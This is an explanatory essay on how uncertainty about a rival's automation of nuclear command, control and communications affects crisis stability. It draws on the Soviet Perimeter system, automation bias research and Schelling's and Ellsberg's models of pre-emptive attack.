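# How uncertainty about an adversary's autonomy in nuclear command affects crisis stability

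## Nuclear command, human control and crisis stability

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit its orders. Machines have done part of this work since the 1960s. A state's degree of automation is how much machines do at each step and how far a person can in practice check or stop them. Rivals can observe this only partly, and their uncertainty affects crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first out of fear that the other will.

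In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a conventional war at sea when B jams A's main early-warning radar. A's leaders think B probably wants to cover an air raid, but the jamming could also be the start of a nuclear attack, so they consider moving their mobile missiles from garages into the forest. B's satellites will detect the launchers as they leave. An officer in B who studies the images may recognise the move as a precaution, because she knows B has just jammed A's radar. A program that scores the movement against a list of attack indicators may not account for the jamming, and a high score may raise B's alert level before anyone senior has looked at the images. A's leaders do not know whether the officer or the program will assess the movement.

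They might respond to that ignorance by leaving the launchers where they are, for fear of triggering an automated system. They might also decide to strike B's command centres first, reasoning that B's reaction will be automatic anyway. Nobody has established by observation whether doubt about a rival's automation makes states more cautious or more dangerous. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the mere perception that a state is contemplating less human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising, but offers this as a judgement and reports no test of it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, holds that AI's entry into the nuclear field is too recent for an empirical verdict in either direction. Most claims on the subject are therefore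 inferences from how command systems work.

### From sensor to launch

The path from a missile launch abroad to a retaliatory launch at home has five steps: sensing, assessment, decision, transmission of the order, and launch. The American version is unusually well documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes it in detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it involves 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

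Sensing begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket almost at once. Ground stations relay the data to the warning and command centres, where crews in the assessment step judge whether the signal is an attack and how confident they are. They look for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, which in practice means waiting for radar to confirm the satellite detection. Radar can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

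Officers bring progressively more senior people into an emergency conference, ending with the president, who alone can order nuclear use. He can choose from a book of prepared strikes, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait. If he orders a strike, he proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Transmission can take as little as a minute. The launch crews then compare codes and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order's arrival, and submarine-launched missiles in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall either type of missile after launch.

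These times matter because an incoming missile's flight time limits how long a president has to decide before it lands. A missile from Russian territory needs around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine closer to the coast perhaps half that. In the 30-minute case, radar confirmation takes ten minutes, sending the order takes one and firing the land-based missiles takes two, which in theory leaves 17. But officers also have to find the president, connect him and brief him, and some analysts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to decide. Neighbouring states have less time. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer cite India and Pakistan as an example of how proximity shortens the decision window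 and increases the pressure to respond.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials describe a person's role in such a process in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a machine cannot complete a step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine completes the step unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine completes the step and no person can intervene.

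Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop can differ at each step of nuclear command. State B could let a program detect launches with nobody approving each detection, let a second program raise the alert unless a duty officer cancels within two minutes, and still require its president's approval before launching any missile. Humans would then be out of the loop at sensing, on the loop at assessment and in the loop at decision. B's government could truthfully announce that it keeps a human in the loop, and A would still not know how much control humans have at the step that worries it.

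Official statements about human control can be ambiguous. TWZ's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US officers insist people must be "in or at least on the loop", a phrase that covers two quite different arrangements. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds limited clarity about national positions and what the terms mean.

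Even the most automated nuclear command systems leave some role for people. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) define an automated nuclear launch system as one that, once someone has turned it on, could launch weapons without further human intervention. They point out that people still have to design and activate it, and may be able to override it, depending on its programming. Whether there is an override determines whether the system counts as on the loop or out of the loop, and an outsider would have great trouble establishing that one exists.

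### Approval and the power to refuse

A person has formal control over a step if it requires their approval, and effective control if they also have the time and information to refuse. Their signature alone does not prove that they had effective control.

American missile crews illustrate the gap even without AI. The officers in their underground bunkers must authenticate the order and turn their keys, so they are firmly in the loop. But Knight-Boyle explains that they have effectively no context for the order. They cannot tell why the president gave it or whether it answers a real attack, and they work under a presumption that orders reaching them through the chain of command are legal. A few refusals would not help much, because two of the five two-officer crews that control a squadron of 50 missiles are enough to launch. The key-turning procedure protects against a lone officer or a technical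 fault starting a war without an order, but it offers very little protection against a mistaken order. The people with enough information to object are higher up, at the command centre and at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces.

Automation can also weaken human control at those higher levels. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, who take nuclear early warning as one of their two settings, argue that decision-support software formally preserves human authority, while time pressure, cognitive limits and the software's opacity leave people with a marginal role. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid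 failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other fully valid, visible indicators. The size of the effect among missile-warning crews, who train for the job and know the stakes, is unknown, but its direction seems likely to be the same. *When the World's at Stake*, a War on the Rocks article on the dangers of automation in nuclear decisions, similarly warns that merely having humans in the loop will not be enough.

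However, more automation does not necessarily mean less effective control. If software recognises a launch sooner, the people who assess and decide gain minutes, which Horowitz suggests they could use to think more slowly and deliberately. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* attributes the danger to weak human engagement, with passive oversight among the worst conditions, and argues that autonomy does not raise risk by itself. So even if A knew exactly which steps B had automated, it would not know how much control B's officers have.

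### Forces that survive, and forces that may not

Control over a few minutes would matter less if every state could absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later. This ability is called a second-strike capability, and it requires both forces and command links that still work after the attack. Submarines at sea are the usual example of such forces, but a surviving submarine that never receives an order does not deter an attack. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, faults much of the literature for treating a secure second strike as easy to obtain and overlooking how vulnerable command can be.

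A decapitation attack exploits this weakness. It aims to kill a state's leaders or cut their links to its nuclear forces. A government that fears decapitation, or fears for its missiles in their silos, has an incentive to launch early because an attack may soon destroy its weapons or its ability to order their use. This is known as use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The government can try to relieve it in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

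Launch on warning means launching retaliation when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. It saves the silo-based missiles but requires acting on a sensor reading. James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), warns that a president could fail to launch during a real attack because he is unsure of it, or could launch missiles that nobody can call back when there is no attack. Critics of the prompt option, as the Congressional Research Service summarises them, note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War and say that a president unable to launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that he can already wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. That defence is reasonable for a system in which people assess the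 warning, but it applies poorly to a rival that may use software for that step, and A cannot know whether it applies to B.

Predelegation gives lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, so that killing the leadership does not prevent retaliation. The drawback, described in a chapter of Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, is that leaders authorise military action without knowing exactly when or how their subordinates will use that authority. A dead hand system goes further and is meant to ensure retaliation with little or no further human decision after an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off. The known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, although by most accounts it left the last step to an officer.

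Crisis stability is lacking when A and B each believe that whoever strikes first will come off better, and each suspects the other of believing it. Neither wants war, yet each has a reason for pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. If both trust their second strike, that reason largely disappears, and war should come only if one of them chooses to fight over a core interest. Writers often discuss crisis stability as "strategic stability", a term that Schwartz and Horowitz note can also mean, much more broadly, the absence of any military conflict between nuclear-armed states.

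A nuclear war can also begin without either side wanting one. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the act to cross its rival's threshold for escalation. For example, A might disperse its launchers and B might take this for preparation to fire. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised actions, such as a launch that no leader ordered. Uncertainty about B's automation affects both, because A has to estimate a threshold that may be set in B's software and the probability that the software will malfunction.

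### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always launch when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. Every nuclear state wants both, but measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. Arceneaux, who takes this always/never dilemma from the political scientist Peter Feaver, gives two examples. Predelegation speeds up a response but removes layers of approval that might have prevented an unwanted launch. Strict central oversight guards against an unwanted launch but slows the response, leaving the arsenal more exposed to pre-emption and decapitation.

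A human in the launch process can cause failures of both "always" and "never", but can also prevent a mistaken launch. The officer may be dead, unreachable or unwilling when a valid order arrives, so the weapons may not "always" launch when ordered. But the same officer may notice that a warning makes no sense, which helps ensure that they are "never" launched by mistake. Replacing the officer with a program reduces the first weakness, because a distributed system can survive the loss of a bunker and is not subject to fear or reluctance. It also removes the officer's check on false alarms. How well the program replaces that check depends on its quality, and designers must train it on simulated data because they have no large record of real nuclear attacks.

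Automation therefore favours "always" when a machine takes over the approval of a launch. It can also favour "never", as permissive action links do by blocking the use of a weapon without the right code. It therefore matters a good deal whether a machine withholds or releases the weapon when it receives no human input. States will probably choose according to their fears. Horowitz expects governments with a secure second strike to take fewer risks with AI, and governments that feel vulnerable to find automation more tempting. His examples of the latter are North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. If this prediction is right, the rivals with the most to fear from a disarming attack are also the most likely to have given a machine an important role in nuclear command.

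### What exactly a rival does not know

A state may be uncertain about an adversary's nuclear command system in three ways, each of which calls for different information. It may not know the system's design, including which steps are automated and where a person can intervene. It may know the design but not the setting the system is currently in. Or it may know both and still be unable to predict how the system will behave.

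Doubt about the design is the most familiar problem because it resembles ordinary military secrecy. Spies, defectors, procurement records or B's own statements can reduce it.

The current setting of a command system is harder to determine, because command arrangements change during a crisis, when a rival most needs to know them. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, argues that all nuclear states at some point hand over the ability to use the weapons, whatever their rules on authority, but differ in when they do so. Arceneaux also sorts states by this timing. Commanders have the ability in peacetime under delegative control, receive it early in a crisis under conditional control, and receive it late under assertive control. He places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one. Conditional control is especially hard for an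 observer to assess, because they may have watched a tightly centralised system for years and must now guess whether the switch has happened. History offers little help because states have rarely left their peacetime postures, which is why much of the command architecture is unobservable, according to the summary of Narang's paper. Narang and Arceneaux are writing about delegation to people, but the point extends readily to machines. An automated alert or launch function may exist for decades and be live for a week, and changing a software setting need not involve any vehicle movements that a satellite could photograph.

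B may share A's doubt about how its system will behave. Shanahan writes that no modelling or simulation can capture the whole American nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis, and he warns that several AI models working together could produce outcomes that nobody programmed. Human officers are also unpredictable, and tired or frightened ones make terrible mistakes. But A's leaders have some basis for guessing how a frightened officer thinks, and they can try to telephone her superiors. They have much less basis for predicting a program that has never operated during a real attack. B could in principle remove the doubt about design and setting by opening its system to inspection, though this might compromise its security. It could not tell A how the system will respond to a jammed radar and a column of launchers moving at night if its own engineers have never seen that combination.

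## What is automated in nuclear command and what a rival can find out

As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to letting machines order a nuclear strike. Several people who worked on Perimeter, its "dead hand" system, later talked about it, and some Soviet documents have become public. Perimeter is therefore also the best available case for judging how much a rival can learn about another state's automation.

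The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared decapitation, a strike that would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, traces that fear to the late 1970s. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that targeted the Soviet leadership, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The United States was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. With Perimeter, a Soviet leader would not have to decide on retaliation within those minutes, because he could switch the system on and leave the decision to officers in a bunker.

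### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. Pavel Podvig's working paper *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) describes how leaders could change this. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use portable terminals to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order itself under certain conditions. The preliminary command did not launch any missiles, so the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high, and Soviet leaders could have sent it before they believed the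 warning.

The reserve post then needed evidence that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger for the system, told an American interviewer in 1993 that it used seismic, light and radiation sensors. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes the interview. Because Perimeter required evidence of explosions, it was much less vulnerable to false alarms from a faulty satellite than a launch-on-warning system would have been.

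The officers at the post also had to establish that they had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. According to Hoffman, three or four duty officers with a checklist sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They had to confirm that the leadership had switched the system on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that seismic and other evidence showed nuclear strikes. If all three conditions held, they had the authority to launch.

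They would have launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, described these rockets in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the New York Times article that made the system public. The rockets stood in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles from the radio station that triggered them. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the missile fields and transmit launch orders directly to the missiles, which would fire without any action by local crews. The system entered service in 1985, according to Hoffman's obituary of Colonel Valery Yarynich, one of its engineers, in West Hawaii Today (2012).

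### The dispute over the trigger

The main accounts agree about the command rockets but not about what would have launched them. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. In his description, the equipment detected the break in communications and the explosions, composed a launch order with unlock codes, and transmitted it, so the officers would have been little more than technicians. Hoffman, by contrast, calls the officers a "human firewall". He says that the Soviets planned a version without people but dropped it because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers.

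Former Soviet officials also contradict one another about whether the military deployed an automatic trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), which published the Pentagon study's interviews, reports that General Andrian Danilevich said the military had explored such a trigger but halted its development as dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said the military had deployed it but would activate it only in a crisis. Surikov, who gave the most specific account, said that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, and the trigger "was never realized".

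Surikov's testimony deserves some weight because an engineer has little reason to play down his own invention, though it survives only as a summary from the interviewer's notes. Soviet documents also support Podvig. They record a 1980s proposal to activate an automatic mode during a period of tension and notify the adversary. The proposal did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated in that mode.

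Blair, Hoffman and Podvig all relied on Yarynich, so their accounts are not independent. He gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, worked with Hoffman on his book, and wrote the 2003 study that Podvig cites for much of the procedure. Even so, Blair and Hoffman describe the bunker crew differently, and Podvig concludes that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the crew had. A fully automatic Perimeter therefore looks unlikely, but it is unclear whether the officers could have chosen not to launch once their checklist was complete. If they had no such choice, Perimeter was in effect a dead hand operated by people, but if they did, it was closer to predelegation, which the Soviet leadership supposedly refused to practise. Blair (2014) calls predelegation "anathema" to the Soviet political culture of central control, but still describes the dead hand as an apparatus that automated retaliation.

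Perimeter's present condition is harder to establish. In 1993 Blair reported that Russia kept it on alert and was paying to modernise it. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the same forces, has discussed it as a working system and warned that few missiles would be left by the time it acted. Russia has declared that Perimeter exists, but outsiders infer its current design from what they know of the 1980s system. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same, because the geography and short warning times behind them have not changed.

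### What other evidence there is, country by country

Evidence about current practice comes in three grades: declared by the government concerned; reported by insiders, foreign governments or analysts; and inferred from other facts. Very little of what governments have declared concerns software.

Russia declared in its 2020 doctrine that it might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data about a ballistic missile attack, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as clearly allowing launch on warning. He adds that Moscow may have published it to make an attacker less certain, so outsiders can only infer whether Russia actually relies on launch on warning.

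Russia has also said it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo with no crew. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its reactor. Because radio penetrates seawater poorly, one can safely infer that Poseidon would navigate by itself over long distances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz's 2026 article, raises the possibility that such a weapon could wait near an enemy coast for years. If Russia used it that way, a person would still approve its release, but perhaps long before the attack, and could stop it afterwards only through a communications link that is hard to maintain. No public evidence suggests that Poseidon would decide to attack on its own.

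The United States declared in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Because the commitment covers "informing" the decision, it includes at least part of the assessment step, though officials still have to judge which actions are critical. The American system has long automated the transmission of launch orders. Horowitz writes that a person had to activate the emergency message system, which then delivered the order to dispersed commanders automatically. He also reports that senior US officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core areas of nuclear command.

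China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's annual studies of the Chinese military describe a shift in China's nuclear posture towards "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the first warhead exploded. The study published in December 2025 says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. China long kept its weapons under tight central control and expected to absorb an attack before retaliating. Under the new posture, it would need to assess warnings and send orders within minutes. It will probably want software for this, but no public evidence shows how much of the assessment it has automated.

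Under North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, a strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. That wording could equally describe a machine or officers with sealed orders. Britain is known to use sealed orders, which are letters from each prime minister telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. France, Britain and the United States have declared that humans will keep control. Almost nothing is public about automation in the Indian, Pakistani and Israeli systems, and most claims about it are inferred from each country's geography and the size of its arsenal.

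### What an outsider could observe at each step

A rival can use satellites, listening posts and spies as well as public statements, and what it can learn differs across the five steps of nuclear command. The entries below are inferences from how such systems work, since states do not publish what they know about each other's command networks.

| Step | What a rival could observe | What would probably stay hidden |
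|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar sites, the directions they face, satellite orbits | Detection thresholds; whether a person confirms each detection |
| Assessment | Command centres and perhaps the size of their crews | Which alarms software forwards; how closely crews check them |
| Decision | Published doctrine and laws; some movements of leaders | Who must agree; whether a reserve post has received authority |
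| Transmission | Antennas, relay aircraft, command rockets, the volume of radio traffic | The content of messages; whether a person or a program composed them |
| Launch | Silos, launchers leaving garages, submarines leaving port, test flights | Whether local crews can withhold a launch |

Sensing and launch are the easiest steps to observe because they need large equipment in particular places. Assessment and decision are the hardest to observe, and their automation matters most to a worried rival. Podvig has studied the Russian system for decades but can say only that an alarm for a "massive launch" may have gone to the General Staff automatically, with lower command centres evaluating it afterwards. He also finds no reliable information about exactly who had to join the leaders' conference call.

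A Soviet test in 1984 shows that a rival can watch command hardware work and still learn little about what it does. Blair recounts that on 13 November, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine exercise. The General Staff had sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. As that rocket flew, it relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and headed for a test area in Kamchatka. American sensors recorded both flights, but nothing about the shape or path of either rocket showed that the first had relayed the launch order to the second.

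Modern software would leave even less for a rival to find. Perimeter needed special rockets, whereas a program that scores warnings or forwards alerts can run on ordinary servers in an existing building. The same antenna can transmit orders written by a general or generated by a program. A satellite photograph of the site would look the same before and after installing the program.

The setting can change within seconds. The Soviet preliminary command was only a message, but it changed what a reserve post was allowed to do as soon as it arrived. An operator today could switch an alert program from advising to acting by confirming a menu choice. A rival might notice signs of a crisis at that moment, such as heavier radio traffic or launchers dispersing, but these would appear under either setting. A state could also switch the program back before an inspector or a spy could check.

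A rival can learn what is automated from people who have worked on the system. Nearly everything public about Perimeter came from Russians who had designed or operated it, including Yarynich and the officials who spoke to the Pentagon's contractor. But Blair's article appeared nine years after the test and two years after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the role of the bunker crew is still in dispute. A government with a good spy could learn more, and sooner, but during a crisis it would still have to decide whether an account of last year's system described the one now running.

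### Why a human in the loop may not be exercising judgement

If a rival established that a duty officer must approve every alert, it would still need to know whether the officer checks the software's assessment or merely accepts it. Automation bias can lead even military crews to accept such assessments unchecked. Horowitz gives an example from 2003, when American Patriot air-defence crews wrongly trusted the system's identification of friend and foe, and friendly fire killed allied airmen.

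Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, and asked them to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

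The participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake, so the results cannot show how often a missile-warning officer would defer to a program. They do suggest that deference depends on the officer's training and experience, which a rival cannot learn from an organisation chart. Two states could have identical approval rules while one trains its crews to look for the software's mistakes and the other trains them to clear alerts quickly.

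The answer may also change over time. Horowitz proposes that users of a new technology first trust it too much, then too little after early failures, and finally about as much as it deserves. In the second phase, officers who distrust a good program may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. However, he suggests that a little excess distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. A rival would have to guess which phase the other side's crews had reached. Those who argue for keeping people at this step usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, but a rival cannot assume that every crew includes someone like him.

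### Who is likely to automate

A government that can learn little by observing its rival may try to predict the rival's choices from the rival's situation. Horowitz, for example, argues that a state has little to gain from a fast but unreliable system if it expects to be able to retaliate after a first strike. He qualifies this argument with "all else being equal" and says it still has to be tested against future evidence.

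The Soviet case fits Horowitz's prediction only after some adjustment. According to Podvig, Moscow was fairly confident that enough missiles would survive an attack if someone could still send the launch order. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Surikov disagreed, telling his interviewer that truly knowledgeable leaders did not trust their missiles or their communications to survive an attack. If Podvig is right, the weakness that led to Perimeter was in command, and a rival counting Soviet missiles would have overestimated how secure the Soviet leadership felt. The prediction would then work better if "second-strike capability" included a leadership's confidence that its orders will get through.

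But states with the same vulnerability can respond to it differently. Blair describes declassified studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents responded by giving generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Moscow faced the same problem but distrusted such delegation, and built Perimeter. Horowitz lists regime type as a separate influence, because autocrats often distrust their own armed forces. An insecure autocracy may therefore be more inclined to automate than an equally insecure democracy, which would make North Korea one of the most likely candidates. This pattern is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish it.

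Governments have reasons not to delegate the launch decision to a machine, but these may not stop every government from doing so. Horowitz sets them out: leaders want to keep control over escalation, militaries want weapons that work as intended, and nobody can fully test a program for nuclear war. The Soviet leadership's reluctance to use an automatic trigger supports the more reassuring view that no government will ever delegate the decision. But if Surikov's account is accurate, his director and a senior party official had approved the trigger before Akhromeev stopped it. The decision might have been different under another chief of staff or in a worse year.

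In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, 2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might also need an AI-based system, with predetermined responses, that would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI were shortening the time between detecting an attack and being hit by it, and that a president might soon have too little time to understand the warning, choose a response and send the order.

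The worry about shrinking warning time is legitimate, but the proposed remedy goes further than Perimeter did. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, whereas the proposed system would presumably have to act on sensor data before any explosion. American submarines at sea also weaken the case for such haste, since they can retaliate after the land-based missiles are gone, if an order reaches them. Better protected communications or a reserve command post would help that order get through more directly, without relying on a program to distinguish a real attack from a false one.

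Washington declared the opposite policy three years later, so the article does not refute Horowitz's prediction about what secure states will do. But it does make it harder to rely on the blanket claim that no government would delegate launch to a machine. If specialists in a country with a large submarine force can argue for delegation in public, a rival has to allow for the possibility that officials in a less secure country may be arguing for it in secret. According to Hoffman, the Americans did not know during the Cold War that Perimeter existed, so they could hardly have known that Soviet leaders had considered and rejected removing the men from the bunker.

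## How doubt about a rival's automation becomes pressure to act first

A government that cannot tell whether officers or programs control a rival's missiles may consider attacking first in a crisis. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy from the late 1950s, described how two sides might consider this even if both prefer peace. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be reasoning the same way.

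In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this spiral could trap two rational players. The answer he developed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) is less alarming than the burglar story suggests.

### When striking first pays

Suppose state A must choose between striking state B now and waiting. Let F be A's loss in a war that it starts, S its loss if B strikes first, and q the chance that B will strike if A waits. Peace costs nothing. Striking costs A the amount F for certain, and waiting costs it qS on average. Striking therefore pays only if

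q > F/S

The numbers below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities. Let S, A's loss if B strikes first, be 100. If B has secure forces that would survive and retaliate, A might lose 95 even after striking first, so striking would reduce its expected loss only if A put the chance of an attack by B above 0.95. If A could destroy most of B's forces and hold its own loss to 40, the threshold would fall to 0.40. A warning that left A 60 per cent sure of an attack would then be enough to justify a strike, but it would be far from enough if B's forces were secure.

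Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". He expressed it in terms of how much a government values each outcome, which reduces to F/S when the loss from peace is zero. He argued that a state should want its rival's critical risk to be high, because any warning system periodically produces ambiguous signs of attack, and a rival with a low threshold could rationally strike in response. The main way for a state to raise its rival's threshold is to protect its own retaliatory forces without adding much to its ability to strike first. His examples were missile submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and missiles that were mobile or in hardened shelters. If these forces are secure enough, the rival should prefer to wait even when it is certain of being attacked.

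Schelling's own version allows for both sides attacking at once. He gives peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack *h*, being surprised −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some chance, P, of attacking when he should not, because he is irrational, because the other side has misjudged what he wants, or because somebody launches the force by mistake. A faulty launch program would be another such cause. Waiting is better than attacking as long as the other player's P is below 1 − *h*.

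With *h* at 0.5 and a 0.2 chance of an unwanted attack on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking only 0.40, so both wait. If one player's chance rises to 0.8, waiting is worth −0.14 to the other player and attacking 0.10, so the other player attacks. The more dangerous player can predict this and attacks too. In this model, one unreliable command system is enough to cause a war, even if the other side's is perfect.

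Schelling also let the players move in turn, with a new chance of an unwanted attack at every move. A chance of 0.05 per move adds up to about 0.40 over ten moves, which would just exceed the threshold for striking a rival with vulnerable forces. A player who foresees this cumulative risk has a reason to attack at his first move. A long crisis with a rival whose software might malfunction could therefore be dangerous even if the risk on any one day were small.

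### How fear adds to the danger

In these calculations, Schelling found that two calm players who both know the basic chances of an unwanted attack do not frighten each other into a higher risk, a result that somewhat undercut his own purpose. If the danger is already large enough to make one of them attack, both do. Otherwise, both can see that it is too small. The spiral of suspicion between the householder and the burglar does not arise, because what each thinks the other is thinking makes no difference to the result.

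He could produce a spiral only by assuming that fear changes the *probability* of an attack, rather than being one input to a yes-or-no decision about whether to attack. Fear has this effect on people when it makes their fingers tighten on the trigger. It may also have this effect on a committee if the members have different thresholds for attacking and chance decides who attends the meeting.

A simple formula captures the effect. Suppose that each side's chance of striking has a part, *s*, that has nothing to do with fear of the other side, such as the chance of a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. The rest grows in proportion to the other side's chance of striking, and *k* measures how strongly. If A and B are alike, then

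q = s + kq, which gives q = s/(1 − k)

With *s* at 0.05, *q* is 0.10 if *k* is 0.5 and 0.25 if *k* is 0.8. The increase builds up in rounds. When *k* is 0.8, a 0.05 chance that B will strike raises A's chance of striking to 0.09, which raises B's to about 0.12, and the increases get smaller until both chances reach 0.25. If *k* is 1 or more, the two chances never settle.

This formula is much cruder than Schelling's mathematics, but it shows how strong the feedback has to be. From a starting value of 0.05, *k* must exceed 0.875 before q passes the 0.40 threshold for striking vulnerable forces, and it must reach almost 0.95 before q passes the threshold for striking secure ones. Ellsberg made the related point in a footnote that the reciprocal fear of attack matters most when the critical risk is low on both sides.

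Automation may affect *k* through the settings of a warning system. In Schelling's most developed model, each player has such a system, which Schelling called "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". It can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and any adjustment that reduces one error increases the other. For example, a setting that catches 90 per cent of attacks might carry a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken "retaliation", while one that catches 99 per cent might carry a 5 per cent chance. A player who becomes more worried about an attack will usually choose the more sensitive setting. That makes him more dangerous to his rival, who then has a reason to adjust his own system.

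Schelling was thinking of rules that people would apply when interpreting radar. His description fits an alert program even better, because an operator can lower the program's threshold in a moment and the program will then apply the new threshold to every signal. Schelling also saw that a rival might be unable to observe the setting, since it depends on how a state will judge evidence in the future and only partly on its equipment. Each player would then choose a setting without knowing the other's, and both would tend to choose more sensitive settings than they would have agreed on together.

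Better warning can also have a calming effect in Schelling's model. A rival that reliably detects attacks is hard to surprise, so attacking it by mistake does the attacker more harm. This gives a player a reason to make his own warning system less sensitive. Schelling also mentions that the householder may know the burglar's ammunition could be wet. The equivalent in nuclear command would be a crew that might fail to launch even when its orders or rules required it. If A believes that B's officers would hesitate, A has less to fear from B's alarms, and B has less reason to expect A to attack out of fear. An automated launch process would remove that reassurance.

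### A rival of unknown type

Now suppose A no longer knows how likely B is to strike, because it does not know whether B's command system is human or automated. Under human command, B has a 0.20 chance of striking if A waits, and A would lose only 40 by striking first, perhaps because B's surviving officers would hesitate or fail to receive orders. Under automated command, B has a 0.50 chance of striking if A waits, because its software may misread the crisis. B is also certain to retaliate if struck, so A would lose 95 by striking first.

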